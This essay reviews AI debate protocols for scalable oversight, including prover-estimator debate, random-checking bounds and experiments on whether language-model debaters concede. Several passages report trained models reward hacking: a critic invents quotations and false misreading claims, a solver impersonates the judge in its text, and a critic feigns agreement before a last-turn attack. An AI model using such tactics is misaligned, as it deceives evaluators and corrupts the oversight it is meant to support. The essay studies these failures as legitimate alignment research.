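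Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also rely on independent evidence. They show that majority votes can make an unstable argument stable if there is enough independent evidence for each claim. For example, if three independent pieces of evidence are each wrong 10% of the time, at least two of them are wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three share one source of error, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. A designer who uses voting to get stability needs this independence for safety as well as usefulness, but the protocol doesn't check for it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* also suggests that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in the proof checker Lean and use the protocol for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

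Barnes's objection matters for early concession because the protocol puts Alice at a disadvantage when Bob is uncertain. If he can't tell whether an argument is valid or obfuscated, he gives it a low probability and is penalized only slightly if it turns out to be valid. The judge then misses a true claim because of the scoring, even if neither debater withdrew it.

### A first attempt to train a prover and an estimator

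Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested the protocol with real language models. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small open model, for each of the two roles. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages that are often several thousand words long. The main claim in each debate was that a particular answer was correct, and two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the final judge.

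The design followed the leader-and-follower idea. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question in each round. The estimator learned after every round from the squared error of its probabilities. The prover learned only after every fifth round, through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for finding the estimator's mistakes and reaching correct answers.

Neither model improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its squared error fluctuated throughout. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the measured difference between its behaviour and the original model's stayed almost flat. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters also showed no clear learning, and the largest took four days for 120 rounds.

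A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version suggests why. The prover's first sub-claim didn't represent the main claim, and the next wasn't directly connected to the first. The estimator put every probability near 50%, even though it could read the passage. The rewards can't train honest argument if the sub-claims have little to do with the main claim.

Guan and Hou say in their abstract that the agents settled into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses. But the prover had barely changed, so it can't have learned much of a strategy. They describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale, yet the first limitations they list are model size and computing power. Their debates were too shallow for serious obfuscation, and they did not test for it. They say the results don't refute the framework. The experiment shows that an equilibrium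 that exists in theory may be hard to reach by training, at least with small models that can't yet break a claim into sensible parts.

### Checking at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that covers the same class of stable arguments with much simpler rules. Bob no longer gives probabilities. He checks whether Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if it isn't, he picks part of it at random.

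Suppose Alice is defending a research paper whose statistical method is justified if most of the published papers in the field support it. She lists 99 papers and says that 66 of them do. If her conclusion is false, no more than 49 really do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has a 26% chance of picking a paper that she has misreported. For a large field where she claims two thirds, at least a sixth of all the papers must be misreported, and his chance is

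1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4

If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single error could overturn her conclusion. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules let him instead point out that her conclusion depends on every one of the 50, and Alice then loses at once.

To cover other kinds of argument, the protocol uses a measure called fractional block sensitivity. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob then picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight.

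Sub-claims can have different weights. Suppose a claim about a drug requires the original data to be genuine and at least two of three repeat studies to have worked, and Alice says the data are genuine and all three studies worked. A false statement about the data would overturn the claim by itself, so that sub-claim gets a weight of 1. Overturning the claim through the repeat studies would take two false statements, so each of those sub-claims gets a weight of 1/2. The weights total 2.5, so Bob asks about the data 40% of the time and about each repeat study 20% of the time. If the claim is false, he has at least a 40% chance of picking a false statement.

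A full debate runs as follows:

1. Alice gives her answer to the main question.
2. She splits it into sub-claims and answers each one. Under a rule that everyone has agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, her answers must imply her main answer, or she loses.
3. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument at those answers. If it is above the limit ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random according to the weights, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
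5. After *d* levels of splitting, the judge checks the one remaining statement, and Alice wins if her answer to it is correct.

If Alice's answer is false at some level, correcting all the false sub-answers below it would overturn her conclusion. Those false sub-answers therefore have a total weight of at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ. So Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them. The same holds at the next level, which gives him a chance of at least

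ρ^−*d*

of ending at a false statement that the judge can recognise. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance is 1/64 per run. About 292 runs give a 99% chance of catching a false answer at least once. If each level had 99 sub-claims, the full argument would end in 970,299 statements.

The cost rises steeply as the majority gets thinner. This table assumes that Alice's argument has the same shape at all three levels:

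| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | Wrong reports needed if the claim is false | Sensitivity | Runs for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 33 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 267 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 745 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 3,545 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 576,000 |

### No reason to concede

An honest Alice wins every run of this protocol, whatever Bob does, if she can answer each sub-claim correctly and her argument stays within the sensitivity limit. If she lies, a Bob who follows the rules will almost certainly catch her over enough runs, whatever strategy she uses. Li and colleagues conclude that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. In prover–estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in a complicated way. The guarantee there also held only on average over many questions, while the new one holds for every question.

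(For Bob, "dominant" needs some care. If he happened to know which paper Alice had misreported, he would catch her sooner by picking it than by choosing at random. The theorem says that he doesn't need such knowledge.)

The argument for conceding to a better-informed opponent therefore fails, because it requires Bob's persistence to be evidence against Alice's claim. When Bob follows the rules, his choice of sub-claim depends only on the structure of her argument and the answers she has given. He would make the same choices with the same probabilities if all her answers were true, so the likelihood ratio is one and she learns nothing from being questioned.

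The argument also required conceding to be the best move for a debater in doubt. In the game with two signals, Bob's challenge could make Alice drop a true claim. Here, she has already committed to an answer before he challenges it, even if he ignores the rules and uses superior knowledge to choose his target. She can't withdraw the answer for a smaller penalty, and she will win anyway if she is right and can answer the sub-claims.

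The theorem doesn't cover Alice's own doubts, because it assumes that an honest Alice can solve every sub-claim. If she is only 70% sure of an answer, she can't report 70%, unlike Bob in prover–estimator debate. She has to answer yes or no, so she will sometimes defend a false claim in good faith.

Small mistakes can hurt Alice even when her main answer is right. If she answers the final statement wrongly in 1% of runs, she has about a 95% chance of losing at least once over 292 runs, while a liar has about a 99% chance of being caught. A single loss is therefore poor evidence of dishonesty. A judge who makes mistakes in 1% of runs would cause the same problem. For the repeated checks to separate honest debaters from dishonest ones, both Alice and the judge need error rates well below the 1.6% chance of catching a lie in a single run.

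### The price of insensitivity

The protocol inherits the limitation Barnes pointed out. A proof with 100 necessary steps has a sensitivity of 100, so Alice loses when the limit ρ is 4, even if every step is correct. Raising the limit to 100 would let her argue, but with three levels of such arguments, Bob's chance of catching a lie would be one in a million per run. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural where each step relies on fuzzy human judgement, since such an argument shouldn't depend on a single detail. This defence is reasonable for surveys of evidence but weak for mathematics.

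They also prove that better rules can't remove the restriction as long as people's judgements are a black box, meaning that a protocol can ask for judgements but can't examine how people reach them. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Anyone who wants to check the conclusion and be right with a probability of at least 1 − ε then needs at least

(1 − 2ε)ρ^*d*

judgements. With ρ = 4, three levels and a 1% error rate, that is 63, compared with the 292 that the protocol uses. For the "50 of 99" argument at all three levels, the minimum is 122,500.

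The proof shows that for any checker that asks *m* questions, some set of final statements would reverse the conclusion if they were false, but the checker has at most an *m*/ρ^*d* chance of asking about any of them. If it asks about none of them, it gives the same verdict whether they are true or false. A checker that asks fewer questions than the minimum misses them too often to be as accurate as required, even if it sees the entire argument in advance and Bob is honest.

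The bound counts the judgements Bob needs as well as those the judge makes, so it doesn't contradict *Debate is efficient with your time*, in which all-powerful debaters leave the judge with very little to read. An all-powerful Bob already knows where the error is and can lead the judge straight to it. A Bob who can find the flaw only by checking needs more judgements.

If arguments are robust enough, Alice may not need an opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show how a single AI system can prove its answer to a weak verifier when a small fraction of wrong judgements wouldn't change the result. The verifier checks a few judgements at random. They argue that a conclusion based on human judgement should be robust in this way, and that designers can help by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They cite a proof that no method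 of this kind works for every computation, because an unstable computation could force the verifier to check every judgement.

Their protocol needs a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice build her argument as the debate proceeds. But Bob already does little in the newer debate. He calculates weights and picks at random, which an ordinary program could do without any information about the subject.

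Going beyond the sensitivity limit would require knowing something about how the judgements work. Chen and colleagues show that a verifier needs to consult the source of answers only once if the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of algebraic formula. A database can be converted into that form. Li and colleagues think it implausible that similar methods could work for human judgement, because someone would essentially have to read the code that produces it. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgement would be enough, or whether Bob could make better use of his ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

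## Language models in debate: do they give up true claims?

Guan and Hou trained language models in prover–estimator debate, but the models barely improved. Most other experiments with language-model debaters use simpler rules. In some, a model argues for or against an answer, and training rewards it for persuading a judge. Models trained this way stop conceding. In other experiments, several models discuss a question with no side to defend and no reward for winning, and they often abandon correct answers.

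### Debaters with no way to concede

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to argue against copies of itself. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading test that Guan and Hou later used. One copy defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Each wrote an opening and then a reply. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted.

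A debater's reward was the judge's final confidence in its answer. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The researchers found no such gain when they trained a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent.

The rules included no move for conceding. A debater could have written that its opponent was right, but that would presumably have pushed the judge's confidence in its own answer, and so its reward, close to zero. In the game with two signals, this would correspond to a *c* of about 1. The task also required persistence, because one side in every debate had to defend a wrong answer. The experiment therefore can't show whether a debater would give up a true claim, but it does show that a judge can benefit from debates in which neither side concedes.

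### A critic that stopped conceding

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, gave one debater a real opportunity to concede. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task well.

One model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family played both Alice and Bob. Alice solved a competition maths problem, and Bob wrote a critique of her solution, with a limit of 50 to 150 words. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether her final answer was correct. Alice's reward was her share of the votes, and Bob's was the remainder.

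Bob's standard instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. He ended up behaving the same way when his instructions told him never to suggest that a solution was correct. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and quibbled about wording, which seldom won him a majority of the votes.

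A truthful critic would have moved in the opposite direction, confirming more solutions as Alice's accuracy rose from slightly below 67% to a peak of about 75%. Inability to judge the solutions is not a good explanation either. In a separate test, the model learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for doing so.

The reward explains the change better. If Bob confirms Alice's answer, she will get most of the votes, so conceding is nearly a full loss for him. In the game with two signals, a debater who would lose that much by conceding never concedes. Bob's early concessions were a habit that reduced his reward, and training removed it.

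Debate still helped after that habit disappeared. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when trained on the true answers. Without a critic, she also learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or Bob, and her accuracy fell as training continued. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a summary also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney. They accept that he may lie, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training.

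But Bob needed restraints, because in preliminary runs without a word limit he won almost every debate and Alice's accuracy fell sharply. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. Giving Alice a rebuttal made the judge more reliable, but her instructions told her to argue as hard as she could against Bob's critique, so she wasn't invited to concede either.

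Kenton and colleagues also tried debates that could end in a draw, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to reducing the penalty for conceding during training. These debates did no better than training without a critic. The runs were preliminary, so they don't show whether allowing draws caused this result.

Another experiment from about the same time used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for both debaters and a smaller Llama model as the judge. Kenton and colleagues note that the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. In the longer debates, the critic would first say that a solution seemed correct, then condemn it in the final turn, when the other debater could no longer reply. An apparent concession can therefore be a tactic, and an opponent who trusts it may lose.

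### Is pressure to win necessary?

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training without changing any model's weights. It sampled 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution, then favoured the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the favoured solutions more accurate. Also favouring the most persuasive critiques made almost no further difference.

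This suggests that a critic can be useful without the pressure that made Bob stop conceding. Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite after preliminary runs in which untrained critics did no better than no critic. The Arcadia method can't resolve this disagreement because it only selects among responses the model already writes, whereas training can teach the model new tactics.

Arcadia's critics also had no private space to reason. They often announced several flaws and withdrew them all before finding a real one. The team writes that the judge would by then be very suspicious of the real one too. Retracting a bad objection can therefore hurt a debater even when the rules don't penalize it, so a debater trained to win has a reason never to retract anything.

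In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer gave a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic then decided whether to agree with it. Neither could change position later, and both could win. The researchers didn't train the debaters, so a critic lost nothing by agreeing.

They compared these debates with a proposer arguing alone, using a score that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no measurable difference in the other two. One of the three gains was only 7 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as it did without the critic. Debate helped only where the critic was better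 than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

A debater concedes too early if more debate would have improved the verdict. In one comparison, Elasky and colleagues found that judges did just as well without any rebuttals, so a concession after the opening statements would not have measurably worsened the verdict. But these judges could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. In the QuALITY debates, the judge depended on the debaters for quotations, so an early concession could have deprived it of evidence.

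### Correct answers lost in discussion

Models with no side to defend can change their answers freely. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) put models in groups of three and gave them 100 questions from each of three tests, repeating the experiment with five random seeds. Each model first answered alone. Then, in each of two rounds, it read the others' answers and reasoning and answered again. The majority's answer counted as the group's.

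The table gives the accuracy of the majority answer before and after discussion for five of the ten groups:

| Group | Common sense | Exam questions | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral-7B | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
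| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

All ten groups did worse on common-sense questions after discussion. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but overall, more of the models' individual answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

A rational listener will sometimes give up a true claim, as Bob did in the nine-state example. But over many questions, a calibrated listener that updates correctly should not lose accuracy, because it could always have kept its first answer. So the overall loss of accuracy is better evidence of poor updating than any single change of mind.

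Wynn and colleagues also found that a model was most likely to abandon a correct answer when neither of the others agreed with it. They take this as evidence of social influence. But a rational model should also give way more often when it is outnumbered. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. If one of them disagrees with the other two, the odds that it is right are

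(0.75 × 0.25 × 0.25) to (0.25 × 0.75 × 0.75)

or 1 to 3. It should switch, because its answer has only a 25% chance of being right. If the other two are each right only 60% of the time, its chance is 57%, and it should keep its answer. The models in the experiment had little to go on in deciding which case they were in, since their prompts didn't say how reliable the others were.

If the worry about debate is right, models should give up true claims more often when a peer is stronger. None of these studies isolates that effect. In the groups with a Llama majority, replacing the third Llama with the weaker Mistral roughly doubled the loss of accuracy on all three tests. This hints that models give way even to weaker peers, but we can't tell from the majority's accuracy which models changed their answers or whose arguments persuaded them.

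The researchers also told the models that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise the total. The models abandoned correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. But this payoff was only described in the prompt. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's actual reward overrode the instructions in the prompt, so the failure of a described payoff is little evidence of what training would achieve.

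### Both sides expect to win

A model with a side to defend seems to have the opposite problem. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated six policy motions from assigned sides. Each debater gave three speeches and, after each one, placed a "bet" by stating its chance of winning. The study ran 60 debates in each of four conditions, and the bets were private in three of them.

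| Debaters | Average bet after the first speech | Average bet after the last speech | Debates in which both ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Identical copies | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies told that their chance was 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies that could see each other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

In a single debate, both sides can be more than 75% sure of winning, because two people with different information can both rationally expect to win. Prasad and Nguyen call such a pair of estimates a logical impossibility. In the harvest bet example, Alice and Bob each put their own chance at 2/3. The models also had different information, since each stated its bet before seeing the opponent's latest speech.

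The averages are stronger evidence of overconfidence. Exactly one side wins each debate, so calibrated debaters' bets must average 50%, however the information is divided between them. Debaters whose bets average 83.3% can't be calibrated. The average also shouldn't rise as the debate goes on, because a debater who expects to become more confident should already be more confident.

Debaters like these don't update as the agreement theorem requires, so we can't use it to predict when they will concede. The copies that could see each other's bets came closest to meeting the theorem's conditions. Each could learn that an identical opponent also expected to win, yet their confidence rose by about as much as when the bets were private. Even if a debater had reason to dismiss the other's bet as a bluff, that wouldn't justify becoming more confident.

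These bets were about winning rather than truth, but the decision to concede depends on the chance of winning. A debater that gives itself an 83% chance expects a payoff of 0.66 from continuing, so it wouldn't concede even if conceding carried no penalty. Such overconfidence would prevent both premature and well-founded concessions.

### Confidence that says little about accuracy

When models can change their answers during a discussion, their confidence can reasonably rise, because someone who is 60% sure of an answer and then learns more will usually end up surer of either that answer or a new one. But confidence should rise mainly when the final answer is right. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), it rose by 10.5 points in discussions that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one. Models with wrong answers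 finished close to 90% confident.

A second round of discussion doesn't seem to correct this. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) examines groups of identical models that check whether a source supports a claim. Their second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but only at 0.10 with being correct. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for answers given with 60% to 70% confidence.

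Stated confidence also can't help models decide whom to believe if it is nearly the same for everyone. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), more than half of the teams of Qwen or Ministral models began with every member stating exactly the same confidence. The two people who rounded their dice estimates to 15% had the same problem. On one set of hard maths questions, Ministral models in debate averaged 98.1% confidence and were right 14.4% of the time.

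The experiment also had models reconsider their answers alone. The difference between their confidence in right and wrong answers was smaller in debate than when they worked alone. For Llama on the same maths questions, it was 9.3 points alone and 7.4 points in debate, so debate made its confidence slightly less informative about whether its answers were right.

Even so, models defer to confident peers. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models discussed questions about cause and effect, and each was more likely to change its answer when the other was more confident. After changing its answer, a model often became surer of the new one, while a model that held firm lost no confidence. This persuasion sometimes helped, as in the 577 cases where discussion corrected a first speaker that was more than 90% confident in a wrong answer. Deferring to a confident peer makes sense when confidence tracks accuracy,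 but confidence hardly tracked accuracy in the other experiments.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes training models to state calibrated confidence and to use other models' stated confidence properly, with a reward that combines accuracy and calibration. Such training would make a peer's stated probability closer to the kind of evidence the agreement theorem assumes. But a debater rewarded for winning would have a reason to overstate its confidence whenever that impressed the judge.

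### What persistence earns from a biased judge

A debater's chance of winning also depends on the judge's habits, such as favoring whoever speaks first. Liu and colleagues showed 369 people debates about detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges were right 63% of the time when the model accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second.

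If both debaters knew these figures, with 1 for winning and −1 for losing, they would expect the following payoffs from continuing:

| Debater | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Accuses the culprit, speaks first | 63% | 0.26 |
| Accuses the culprit, speaks second | 41% | −0.18 |
| Accuses an innocent suspect, speaks first | 59% | 0.18 |
| Accuses an innocent suspect, speaks second | 37% | −0.26 |

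If the penalty for conceding is below 0.18, a debater who speaks second should concede even when it is certain it has named the culprit, and its opponent should keep accusing an innocent person. Neither choice is due to doubt about the claim.

The effect of speaking order is less certain than it appears from these figures, because the study used only four stories and never changed the speaking order within a story. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference may have arisen because one pair was easier to solve. The direction of the effect could also depend on the judge and the format. In the sequential debates that Carro and colleagues studied, speaking second was an advantage.

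Rhetoric can raise a debater's chance of winning enough that it should defend a claim it would otherwise concede. If the penalty for conceding is 0.2, which puts the threshold at 40%, a debater with a 35% chance of winning should give up. If jargon and padding add the 8.6 percentage points that Liu and colleagues measured, its chance rises to 43.6% and it should continue. Their figure may be higher than usual, because they kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge.

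Only 30% of judges correctly identified the side using the technique. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. It isn't clear whether directing judges towards physical evidence would make them more accurate, since better judges may look for it anyway.

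### Updating or compliance

A model may give up a claim because it learned something from the disagreement, or only because its input seems to call for it, and its words can be the same in both cases. Kenton and colleagues saw a clear case of compliance when they told one model, Bob, to mislead the judge. Early in training, Bob sometimes accepted plainly faulty maths. Because it was following instructions, its agreement was no evidence that the maths had persuaded it.

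The prompts in group discussions can have a similar effect. Wynn and colleagues asked each model to use the others' reasoning as "additional advice" and give an updated answer, and a compliant model could read this as a request for a different answer. A control group that reconsiders alone shows how many changes come from the request. Hao and colleagues used this control with their copies of GPT-4o, and so did *The Cost of Consensus*. A study without it will attribute some changes to peer influence when the prompt caused them.

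To test whether the remaining changes were rational, which the control can't show, an experimenter would have to vary the peers' reliability, tell the model how reliable they are, and compare its changes of mind with a Bayesian benchmark. In the yes-or-no example, a rational model switches when two peers as reliable as itself disagree with it, but keeps its answer when the peers are right only 60% of the time. A compliant model would switch in both cases. None of these studies makes this comparison with a Bayesian benchmark.

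Asking models privately what they believe helps only partly. Prasad and Nguyen kept most of the bets private to discourage bluffing, but the models' written reasoning sometimes didn't match the numbers they gave. When the instructions said the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average opening bet was 50.0%, so the beliefs models state can also come from following the instructions.

Changing the reward while holding the evidence fixed would show whether a debater concedes because of incentives. The training by Kenton and colleagues comes close to this test, because Bob stopped conceding as he learned what earned reward. But Alice's solutions were changing at the same time, and the reward Bob lost by conceding stayed roughly the same throughout.

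None of these studies varies the cost of conceding and the information gap together, though the worry about debate depends on both. The game with two signals predicts what such an experiment should find. If Bob's signal is only as reliable as Alice's, at 70%, an honest challenge lowers her credence only to 50%, and she should defend the claim whenever conceding has a cost. If his signal is right 90% of the time, her best choice depends on that cost:

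| Reliability of Bob's signal | Alice concedes at *c* = 0.2 | Alice concedes at *c* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 73% | 0% |

An experimenter could reproduce this by giving two copies of a model documents of known reliability and training them under each penalty for conceding. A merely agreeable model would concede in all four cells, and an overconfident one would concede in none. A model that had learned only that the penalty for conceding is small would concede in every cell of the left-hand column, even when its opponent's documents were no more reliable than its own.
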